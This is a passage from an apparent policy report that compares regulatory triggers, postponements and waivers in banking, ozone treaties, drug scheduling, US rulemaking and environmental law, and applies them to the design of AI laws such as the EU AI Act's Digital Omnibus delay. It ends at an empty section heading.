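American law gives bank regulators less choice once a bank is short of capital. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its 1991 report *Bank Supervision* that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a "tripwire" system, in which specific unsafe practices would force regulators to respond. Congress passed a version of this system, called prompt corrective action, the same year.

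The law sorts banks into five tiers, mainly by three ratios. Two of them divide a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, the first using total capital and the second using only Tier 1 capital, which consists mostly of shareholders' equity. The third, the leverage ratio, divides Tier 1 capital by total assets without weighting them for risk. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the limits that applied during the financial crisis:

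| Tier | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Regulators can restrict deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8%, or | below 4%, or | below 4% | Bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6%, or | below 3%, or | below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
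| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three tiers, and 270 of them failed. Each of those failures caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, although a main goal of the law was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into these tiers, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' finances, prompt corrective action was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant.

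The main problem was that the law relied on capital, which falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad and the bank has recognized the losses. Nearly half of the 270 banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less when they failed. Other figures showed trouble earlier. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 percent at comparable healthy banks. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that regulators had implemented the law appropriately but that the suddenness of the downturn and the law's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

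Regulators often knew about the problems already, so better information alone would not have been enough. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch or review list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators had the power to intervene during that time, but in many cases they did nothing or waited until the final days before the bank failed or triggered the mandatory measures. Those measures also started too late.

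These figures probably understate the benefits because they don't count banks that kept extra capital to stay out of the lower tiers, which officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said was common. The 90-day deadline also gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. It helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to spare them. The deadline helped less with the largest banks, some of which received emergency assistance instead.

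An AI law could set a deadline for the regulator to respond once it has concerns about a model, so that it doesn't delay acting on them. For example, the regulator could have thirty days after putting a model on a watch list to order more testing or publish its reasons for not doing so. A regulator could avoid the deadline by keeping the model off the list, so outside evaluators would also need a way to add models, much as the EU's scientific panel can send the Commission an alert.

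Prompt corrective action also gives regulators useful discretion to be stricter, but not more lenient, than the capital tiers require. After giving a bank notice and the chance of a hearing, they can treat it as if it were in a lower tier than its capital ratios indicate because its practices are unsafe. A similar clause would let an AI regulator impose stricter duties than a model's test scores required, with the scores still setting the minimum.

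### Changing a treaty without ratifying it again

Mandatory action works for a single national regulator, but sometimes many governments have to change a rule together. They usually do this by amending a treaty. An amendment normally binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for tightening the phase-out schedule of a chemical the treaty already covers or changing the figure for how much damage a chemical does. The treaty text in *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)* (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, 2023) requires the parties to base these decisions on scientific assessments. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a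 majority of the other countries taking part in the vote.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the official notice unless the parties choose another date, according to the clause quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) reports that most of the decisions the parties made in Vienna on 7 December 1995 came into force for everyone eight months later, on 5 August 1996, without national ratification.

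The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, and the parties agreed more in 1999, 2007 and 2018. They used the procedure often while scientists were learning how serious the damage was and industry was finding substitutes, and much less often afterwards.

Adjustment is fast only for chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new group, such as the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many of the original chemicals, the parties needed an ordinary amendment and a new round of ratification. The same division makes sense for AI agreements. Governments could accept in advance that a majority may change a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but they are unlikely to let a majority bring a new category of software under the agreement.

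The procedure could also help California, New York and Illinois, which share a threshold that none of them has much reason to change alone. If their legislatures agreed in advance to adopt a joint decision, one vote could change all three laws, subject to each state's constitutional limits on delegating such powers.

The comparison with ozone fails because the danger of an AI model is harder to measure. Countries could count tonnes of each ozone-depleting chemical and multiply them by an agreed figure for the damage per tonne. They also had little reason to fear that a rival would gain a military advantage by continuing to make refrigerants. Governments that disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and suspect each other of hiding more capable ones, would be much less willing to let a majority bind them.

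### Temporary bans on new drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act lets officials act within weeks when a new drug appears. To control a drug permanently, they need a scientific evaluation by the health department and an assessment of eight factors, including how likely the drug is to cause dependence. Chemists can change a molecule slightly and sell the result long before that process ends. In 1984 Congress therefore allowed the Attorney General to place a drug temporarily in Schedule I, the strictest category. The Attorney General has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

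The DEA must find that the ban is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the eight factors, namely the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. It must also publish a notice at least thirty days before issuing the order, inform the health department and consider its comments. The order expires after two years, but the DEA can extend it by up to one year if it has started the procedure for a permanent ban.

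Requiring notice before a temporary ban can help stop a bad decision. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the two main active compounds in kratom, a plant that many Americans use for pain or to get off opioids. Users protested, members of Congress objected, and in October the agency withdrew the notice and asked for public comments instead. The temporary procedure did not require the DEA to do this, but the thirty-day notice period gave opponents time to organize.

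The expiry date has been less effective. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by their chemical structure, so that chemists could not escape the ban by changing one part of the molecule. The order was due to expire in February 2020. Congress extended it repeatedly, at first for little more than a year and later sometimes for only a few months, before making the ban permanent in July 2025. The deadline did make legislators vote, which they might never have done otherwise, but the temporary ban lasted more than seven years.

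An AI regulator could use the same combination of a specific finding, a short notice period and a fixed expiry date to extend duties to a class of models below the compute threshold. Defining the class by what the models can do would prevent developers from avoiding the duties by renaming or slightly retraining a model. But thirty days' notice might encourage a developer to publish a dangerous model sooner, so the law could require the developer to delay the release until the notice period ends.

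Schedule I also shows the drawback of an all-or-nothing response. Scientists need special registration to study drugs in that category, so a fast ban can slow the research that would show whether the ban was justified. A temporary AI rule should exempt evaluators and security researchers from the start.

### Rules without public comment

The DEA can use this power only to add controls, and every order expires. The "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the most widely used fast procedure in American government, has neither limit. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before they adopt it, but the exception lets them skip this step if it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*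 (2026), the Attorney General's original manual on the Act gave an example of good cause in which immediate safety was at stake.

Agencies soon used the exception for much more than safety. GAO's 1998 report *Federal Rulemaking* found that agencies had published about half of their 4,658 final regulatory actions in 1997 without a prior proposal, most often citing good cause. Most of these actions appeared to be administrative or technical, but 11 were among the year's 61 major rules, the category with the largest economic effects. A 2012 GAO report found that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a proposal.

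GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the most recent count, covers 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025. It identified 128 of them, about 11 percent, that agencies had issued in one of two expedited forms without a prior proposal. GAO selected the rules differently in 2012, so comparing this percentage with the 2012 one doesn't show that the practice has declined. Nearly all of the 128 were interim final rules, which take effect before the public is invited to comment. Agencies cited good cause for 71 percent of the interim final rules.

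The number of expedited major rules rose sharply in the pandemic, to 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, then returned to the earlier range of two to ten a year. A well-functioning emergency exception should follow this pattern. Agencies also asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim final rules, and when they later issued a final version, they almost always documented how they had considered the comments.

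But they never issued a final version of 64 of those rules, or 55 percent. No law sets a deadline for finalizing an interim rule, so an agency can leave one in place indefinitely without responding to public comments. Agencies also published less analysis during the pandemic, reporting the economic effects of only a third of the pandemic rules, compared with 93 percent of the interim final rules they had issued before the emergency. GAO did not assess whether agencies had been right to claim good cause, so its figures don't measure how often they abused the exception.

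Courts are a weak check on agencies that skip public comment without good cause. A judge can strike down the rule, but Coghlan (2025), in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, explains that this becomes less likely once the agency has taken comments afterwards and issued a replacement. Courts may then dismiss the case as moot or treat the missing step as a harmless error. The agency can thus often repair the fault after the rule has already had its effect.

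Since 2025 the White House has encouraged agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations. A presidential memorandum that April told them to do so without public comment where the law allowed. In October the budget office issued guidance on repealing rules it called "facially unlawful". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* says the office encouraged agencies to rely on legal arguments rather than analyses of a repeal's effects. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) reports that the guidance also set presumptive deadlines of 14 or 28 days for the White House's own review. An old regulation rarely creates an emergency that leaves no time for comments. Supporters can argue that commenting on a plainly illegal rule is a waste of time, but the agency itself decides whether the rule is plainly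 illegal.

The same could happen with a compute threshold. A regulator could declare that 10^26 FLOP was so obviously out of date that comment was unnecessary, raise the figure overnight and invite objections afterwards. Developers could release models under the looser threshold before any court ruled on the change. An AI law can prevent this by barring regulators from using the good-cause exception to loosen a duty. For changes that tighten a duty, the law could allow the exception but make the interim rule expire after six months unless the regulator has answered the comments and issued a final version.

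### Bank rules for AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting six mechanisms from Basel III to AI systems that laboratories use internally. These are often their most capable systems and the ones that current laws cover least. A government coordinator would collect standardized reports from laboratories and outside testers. Three scores would then determine how strictly a laboratory must isolate, test and audit each system.

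The main score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is meant to estimate how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. The second score counts hours of adversarial testing and gives more weight to independent testers with full access to the model. With the paper's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access counts as much as five hours by a tester who can only send the model requests. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

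For the whole sector, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, which would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It would track the growth rate of total Effective Compute-at-Risk across the most important laboratories, progress on standard tests, and any results above danger levels declared in advance. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten or relax controls. A dangerous test result for a model could also trigger tighter controls immediately. This combination deals with the main fault of prompt corrective action, because the response to a sudden change doesn't have to wait for a slow measure.

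The index has a flaw, however, because Mehta defines a model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. A model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy factor of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 4 × 10^25. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy factor drops to 0.4 and its score halves, although the model hasn't changed. If every laboratory doubled its models' autonomy at once, their autonomy factors would stay the same and the total would not reflect the increase, even though the index is supposed to detect such sector-wide surges. The test results might reveal the surge, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

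The coordinator could also move the index by changing which laboratories it includes. If the index is a sum over four laboratories of equal size, adding a fifth laboratory of the same size raises it by 25 percent without any technical progress. Statisticians avoid this problem in other indices by comparing the same group before and after, and a law that used the index should require the same.

The banking analogy is weakest on when to relax controls. Basel III gives banks up to twelve months' notice before the buffer rises but lets reductions take effect at once, because banks need to use their saved capital in a crisis. AI controls build up no such reserve, and they need to be tighter when danger is greatest. Mehta would relax them when progress slows, partly because rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. But models rarely lose capabilities,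 whereas lending can shrink back to a safe level. Slower progress may therefore justify less frequent reports, but not removing safeguards from models that are already dangerous.

Mehta acknowledges other differences. Bank capital has to add up in audited accounts, while capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet. Investors constantly reassess a bank's risk, and a central bank can lend to the financial system in a crisis, but neither protection exists for AI. The scores are "estimates layered on estimates" that might give false assurance, and Mehta wants to test them in exercises before relying on them. The paper contains no experiments.

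One lesson from banking does apply directly. Banks that calculated risk with their own models chose convenient assumptions, so regulators required the result to be at least 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives. Mehta suggests that laboratories publish both their own score and one based on standard tables, so that outsiders can see the difference. Mehta also addresses the danger that the coordinator might spy on laboratories, force them to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those that fall out of favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on how the government may use the reports, judicial review and periodic reauthorization by the legislature.

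### Redirecting automated research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a narrower response to one specific danger, that AI systems could take over so much of AI research that progress accelerates beyond anyone's control. Fist, Khan and colleagues made the proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in response to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" development. If pacing becomes necessary, they propose first defining thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. When a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

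A regulator can act on uncertain evidence more easily if the company can move its staff and computers to other work instead of halting, because the company then loses less. A company that has to halt loses its staff's time and the return on its expensive computers, so it has a strong reason to dispute the reading that triggered the halt.

But the boundary between the two kinds of work is unclear. A tool that finds errors in AI-written code makes automated research both safer and faster. A company could relabel much of its existing work as safety research and collect the incentive without changing anything. A regulator could check how much computing power went to each project, but it would also need people who could judge what the projects were for.

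Measurement is also difficult because companies hold most of the evidence. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish information about their progress towards automation, but would legally require public disclosure only on matters such as risk management and incidents. Companies can easily avoid a threshold that depends on figures they report voluntarily, and prompt corrective action would hardly have worked if banks could have chosen whether to file their quarterly accounts.

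Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, and they reject any measure that would systematically disadvantage cautious laboratories or create a regulator likely to be misused. Their proposals therefore concentrate on preparation. Among the bills they discuss is the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, which would require reports on an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This reporting duty is light enough that it could reasonably start automatically. Redirecting a company's research on the same evidence would be a much larger step, and a law should require an official to make and defend that decision.

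## Postponements and waivers

Lawmakers can lighten a duty by postponing it for everyone or by excusing particular firms. In July 2026, the EU made the biggest postponement in AI law so far, delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI safety components in medical devices. These duties require providers to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The first of them were due to start on 2 August 2026.

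European standards bodies were late with the harmonised standards, which turn each legal duty into practical steps. The law presumes that a provider who follows these standards complies. Many member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives both delays as reasons for the postponement.

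### A start date that depended on the Commission

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance" were available (quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). The duties would start six months after the decision for sensitive uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the Commission never made the decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

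This was an adaptation trigger with a backstop. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the availability of standards alone would not have set it off. The Commission also had to find that the available help was adequate, and it could count other tools, such as guidance, towards that finding. It would therefore have been judging partly its own work, since it requests the standards and writes much of the guidance. It could have waited for perfect standards if it was eager to cut red tape, or accepted thin guidance if it was eager to enforce the Act.

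The backstop limited the effect of this discretion. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference for sensitive uses, nor would one after 2 August 2027 for products. The standards bodies, whose committees include people from the companies the Act regulates, could not have postponed the duties indefinitely by working slowly.

Industry was divided on the mechanism. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates and proposed using the Commission's two backstop dates.

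Other groups objected to any delay. The consumer organisation BEUC thought the package went far beyond a targeted change. The EU's data-protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported simpler administration but insisted it must not weaken protection of fundamental rights. According to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, they were also concerned about postponing protection while AI was changing so quickly.

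The Commission had not prepared a separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature". It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but Niestadt mentions no estimate of the harm that the delayed duties might have prevented. A postponement of this size should have had one. People whom a faulty hiring system rejects during the delay are harmed too, even though that harm doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

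According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional mechanism and chose fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which the Commission had proposed as backstops. This removed the Commission's discretion but also ruled out an earlier start. Companies got certainty and the longest delay on offer, which is sixteen months for sensitive uses and twelve for products.

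The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. William Fry had advised clients in December to keep preparing, because nobody knew whether the proposal would pass. Companies that followed such advice spent money that less careful competitors saved. Some companies may now expect another postponement and prepare less for December 2027, which would make a postponement more likely, just as expecting a devaluation makes it more likely in Obstfeld's model. The amendment urges the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time, but the new dates apply whether or not they are ready.

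### Relief that outlasts the delay

The postponement also creates exemptions with no end date. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the duties take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the omnibus, one unit is enough. A company that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those sold to private employers have no such deadline.

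Moving the start date therefore gave companies sixteen extra months and also exempted the systems they launch in those months, potentially for as long as they sell them. The exemption will end sooner for products that change often, but providers have a reason to describe each change as minor. Lawmakers who postpone a duty can avoid this by keeping the original cut-off date for exempting existing products. A hiring system launched in 2027 would then have to comply when the duties begin.

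The omnibus deals better with exemptions that companies grant themselves. A provider may conclude that its system, though used in a sensitive area, isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register their systems in a public EU database. Civil society groups objected. The European Parliament's amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), kept registration but simplified it, as does the final law. Outsiders can still see who has claimed the exemption, and national authorities can ask for the assessment behind it.

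Another provision requires the Commission, by 2 August 2027, to adopt delegated acts that limit some of the high-risk duties for products where other EU safety laws already give equal or better protection. The limits may not reduce the overall level of protection. This is a reasonable way to remove duplicate paperwork. However, the Commission now has a deadline for lightening these duties but none for updating the compute threshold in Article 51(3), although the Act requires both.

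### Waiting until compliance is cheap

The Commission's proposal would have delayed duties until companies had help meeting them. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose delaying some duties until AI systems can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". The two lawyers say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a way to soften that disagreement.

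AI systems will probably become able to run safety tests, watch for incidents and draft reports to regulators. If they do, complying with the same rule will cost less each year. A law that takes effect only once compliance costs have fallen far enough would reduce the risk of regulating too early. O'Keefe and Frazier think it would also protect small firms better than a compute threshold, which only tries to ensure that the firms paying for compliance can afford it. The prospect of the law would give other companies a reason to build AI compliance tools.

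They illustrate the trigger with a hypothetical bill that would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without authorization. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would help a person without advanced biology training to engineer a pathogen, either by raising the chance of success by 50 percent or by halving the cost. At present, human experts have to do much of the work of testing for this. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed with these features:

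- It can determine whether the law covers a model, with no more than 1 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives.
- It is available to all affected firms on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a human reviewer can easily interpret.

All the numbers are placeholders, but an accuracy condition near this level would be hard to meet. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, an evaluator would need to run it on 299 models known to be dangerous without a miss, since 0.99^299 is just under 5 percent. Nobody has 299 models that can help a novice make a pathogen, and building them to check the test would be reckless. The Secretary would have to use harmless substitutes, such as models trained to help with a comparable but safe laboratory task, and decide whether the test's success on them was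 good enough.

The person who certifies whether the test is met therefore has a lot of power. The sample clause lets the Secretary decide "in their reasonable discretion" and doesn't require the department to look for suitable tools, respond to a company that offers one or explain a refusal. A Secretary who disliked the law could leave it dormant by doing nothing. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it would often hear from developers who don't want the test to be met.

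Companies that sell compliance tools would lobby against a postponement, because they would have many more customers once the law was in force. A better clause could use this incentive by letting any vendor submit a tool to a technical agency, which would have ninety days to test it and publish its error rates and price. The duty would start if the tool passed. The agency would have to run the tests itself, since vendors have as much reason to exaggerate a tool's accuracy as developers have to understate it.

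O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main danger, which is that a harmful capability may arrive before the tool that makes compliance cheap. Their trigger measures the cost of the duty, not how badly the public needs it. They also warn that somebody could use an automated pathogen test to train a model to design pathogens better. Some costs will not fall much, because human testers still have to try to break a model's safeguards and software cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release. In a shorter version for Lawfare, they add that firms may still lose money by moving resources away from more productive work.

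The trigger also would not guarantee that compliance stays cheap. The sample clause checks the price once, before the law takes effect, so a sole supplier could charge $10,000 until certification and $100,000 afterwards. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest elsewhere in the paper that regulators approve tools only where several vendors compete, and the same condition would make sense here.

A fixed final deadline like the Commission's would solve much of this. The duty could begin when the agency certifies a cheap tool, when a capability evaluation finds a dangerous model, or after two years, whichever comes first. Developers would still get the benefit of waiting if the tools arrived first, but the duty would begin within two years even if the Secretary were unwilling to act or the market were slow to produce the tools.

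### Waivers for particular AI systems

The AI Act's main waiver is in Article 46. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider normally has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A national market surveillance authority can allow a specific system into use earlier for exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission covers only that country and lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment.

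The waiver lets the provider finish the procedure later, but the authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the underlying requirements. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, which have fifteen days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the waiver was justified. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

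These are good conditions for a waiver, because cost and competitiveness aren't accepted reasons and the risk of losing the results gives police some reason not to claim an emergency lightly. Their main weakness is that an authority can leave sensitive operational information out of its notice when the waiver concerns law enforcement, where the state is most likely to be both buying the system and deciding on the waiver. There is no record to assess yet, because the requirements don't start until December 2027.

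The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would make waivers a routine part of American AI policy. A company developing or using AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder its work. The company would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce those risks. The office would pass the request to the agencies responsible for the regulations.

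Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. An agency would have ninety days to respond, with a possible extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the office could presume it had no objection. The office would also report to Congress on the waivers, so that legislators could consider changing the rules permanently. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it first.

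The bill has a sensible aim, since many federal rules were written for a person driving the vehicle or reading the X-ray, and a supervised trial can show whether those rules still make sense. But ten years is a very long trial for a technology whose leading products change every few months. The presumption of consent is also more dangerous than the fifteen-day rule in Article 46, where silence only confirms a decision a regulator has already made after checking the system. Under the SANDBOX Act, a safety agency could be presumed to consent because it had too few staff to read the application in time.

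### Why exemptions draw less scrutiny

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) gives a general explanation of why waivers are easy to overlook. It defines an "unrule" as any decision that lifts or limits a legal obligation. Some unrules are *carveouts*, exceptions within the rule itself, such as the AI Act's treatment of systems already on the market. Others are *dispensations*, which an agency grants case by case, as in Article 46.

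To find out how common unrules are, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters used software to search American federal laws and regulations for words that impose obligations, such as "must" and "shall", and words that relieve them, such as "exempt" and "waive". They found about one relieving word for every five or six imposing words. The measure is crude because one exemption can matter more than a hundred obligations. It also misses waivers that never appear in the published rules. *The government's hidden superpower* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2020) explains that agencies often have no duty to disclose such waivers.

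Exemptions can have large consequences. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted ships from water-pollution requirements because, as an official later put it, the agency didn't think the area was important. For decades, ships went on discharging ballast water into the Great Lakes, which brought in zebra mussels that clog pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. Most new medical devices reach the market through a procedure that a former head of the Food and Drug Administration called a little loophole that became the rule. It covers products "substantially equivalent" to older ones, so these devices never go through the full safety review.

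American administrative law restrains agencies more when they impose duties than when they lift them. Coglianese and colleagues point to weaker transparency and cost-benefit requirements for lifting duties, and to less searching court review. Opponents of an exemption also find it harder to organize and sue, because the people a waived safety test might have protected usually don't know who they are. A company that has to pay for a new test knows exactly what it has lost and can hire a lawyer.

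This asymmetry is a particular problem for AI law. If a regulator excused a developer from testing whether a model could help with hacking, the eventual victims could be anywhere, and courts would struggle to decide which of them had standing to sue. Rival developers would know about the waiver only if the regulator published it, and they might prefer to request their own rather than challenge it.

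### Exemptions for small refineries

The US Renewable Fuel Standard shows what can happen when an exemption does have organized opponents. The law requires refiners to blend biofuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel, or buy credits from others who have. Congress exempted small refineries until 2011 and let them ask for an extension afterwards if compliance would cause "disproportionate economic hardship". The EPA has ninety days to decide, after consulting the Department of Energy.

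The EPA's original decisions for six years were as follows. Each credit represents the equivalent of one gallon of ethanol.

| Compliance year | Exemptions granted | Credits waived (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 8 | 210 |
| 2015 | 7 | 290 |
| 2016 | 19 | 790 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1,820 |
| 2018 | 31 | 1,430 |

The amount exempted for 2017 was more than nine times that for 2013 and equal to about 9 percent of the national biofuel requirement. This is partly because the law defines a small refinery as one that processes up to 75,000 barrels of oil a day, regardless of who owns it. Coglianese and colleagues note that several large and profitable oil companies received exemptions. A company belonging to Carl Icahn, an early adviser to President Trump, reportedly received one too, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. For 2018 the EPA granted full exemptions even where the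 Energy Department had recommended only partial relief.

Biofuel producers lost sales with every exemption, so they sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the EPA could not "extend" an exemption that had already lapsed, which would have disqualified most small refineries. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling 6–3 in June 2021, in *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association*, so a refinery could seek an exemption again after years without one. Congress had called the exemption temporary, but its loose use of "extend" allowed the exemption to continue indefinitely.

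Under President Biden, the EPA went to the opposite extreme and in 2022 denied 105 petitions, including 31 for 2018 that it had previously granted. It reasoned that refineries recover the price of the credits when they sell their fuel, so the programme could not cause any of them disproportionate hardship. GAO reported later that year that small refineries had on average paid more for credits than large ones, which cast doubt on this theory. It also found that the EPA and the Energy Department lacked proper procedures for making these decisions, and that the EPA often missed its deadline.

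In 2022, the EPA concluded that no petition deserved to succeed. A federal appeals court threw out nearly all of the denials in 2024. In August 2025, with Trump back in office, the agency decided 175 petitions covering 2016 to 2024. It granted full relief for 63 and half for 77, rejected 28 and found 7 ineligible. Four in five petitions succeeded at least partly.

The refineries changed much less than the decisions about them. That doesn't prove any one decision was an abuse, because each administration had a legal theory and the courts faulted both. But "disproportionate economic hardship" was too vague to restrain either administration. An AI law that let a regulator excuse "small developers facing undue burdens" would have the same weakness. To fix it, the law would need to specify how to calculate the burden and require the regulator to count a developer's parent company when deciding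 whether the developer is small.

### Exemptions by email

The written conditions in section 112(i)(4) of the US Clean Air Act are tighter. The President may exempt a plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years if the technology to meet them is not available and the exemption is in the interests of national security. The President can renew the exemption for up to two years at a time, and must report each exemption to Congress. No president had used the power before 2025.

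In March of that year, the EPA set up an email address where companies could request exemptions from nine sets of rules, and gave them until the end of the month. In April, Trump exempted nearly 70 coal-fired power plants. Further proclamations covered chemical factories, plants that sterilize medical equipment, iron-ore processors, a copper smelter and coke ovens. By the end of the year, he had exempted roughly 180 facilities.

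The coal plants are the clearest test of the conditions. Trump declared in his proclamation that the necessary technology did not yet exist in a commercially viable form. But when the EPA tightened the limits in 2024, it estimated that the great majority of plants already met the new limit for fine particles. Electricity supply does matter to national security, and some plants may have had real difficulties, particularly those that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. But a single finding for dozens of plants can hardly reflect the circumstances of each.

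Environmental groups sued over the coal exemptions in June 2025, and over those for chemical plants and sterilizers later that year. Courts are usually reluctant to second-guess a president on national security, and a two-year exemption can expire before the last appeal. The conditions would have been stronger if someone other than the President had to confirm the technical one. Engineers can determine whether a filter exists, and an AI law with a similar clause could let an independent technical body decide the equivalent question, such as whether a safeguard is feasible.

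### How methyl bromide exemptions declined

Farmers used the gas methyl bromide to sterilize soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Because it damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses". A government applying for an exemption had to show that farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that going without the gas would significantly disrupt the market. It also had to show that users were minimizing emissions and that someone was developing alternatives.

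Governments applied for specific amounts for specific crops, usually for one year at a time. A committee of technical experts reviewed each application and often recommended a smaller amount. The parties to the treaty, including countries whose own farmers had already given up the gas, then voted on the application.

The exemptions were large at first. For 2005 the parties allowed the United States about 9,550 tonnes, or 37 percent of what it had used in 1991. This was more than the general limit of 30 percent the year before, although part of the new allowance had to come from existing stocks. The American allowance then fell to about 5,360 tonnes for 2008, 442 for 2014 and 235 for 2016, almost all of it for Californian strawberries. The United States sought no critical-use exemption for 2017 or later.

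Better alternatives explain much of the decline, so the procedure accounts for at most part of it. But the treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine and before shipment, with no cap or yearly vote, and that use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The comparison is imperfect because importing countries often insist on methyl bromide to keep out pests, and substitutes are harder to find. Still, only the exemption that governments had to justify every year almost disappeared.

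### Why some exemptions shrink

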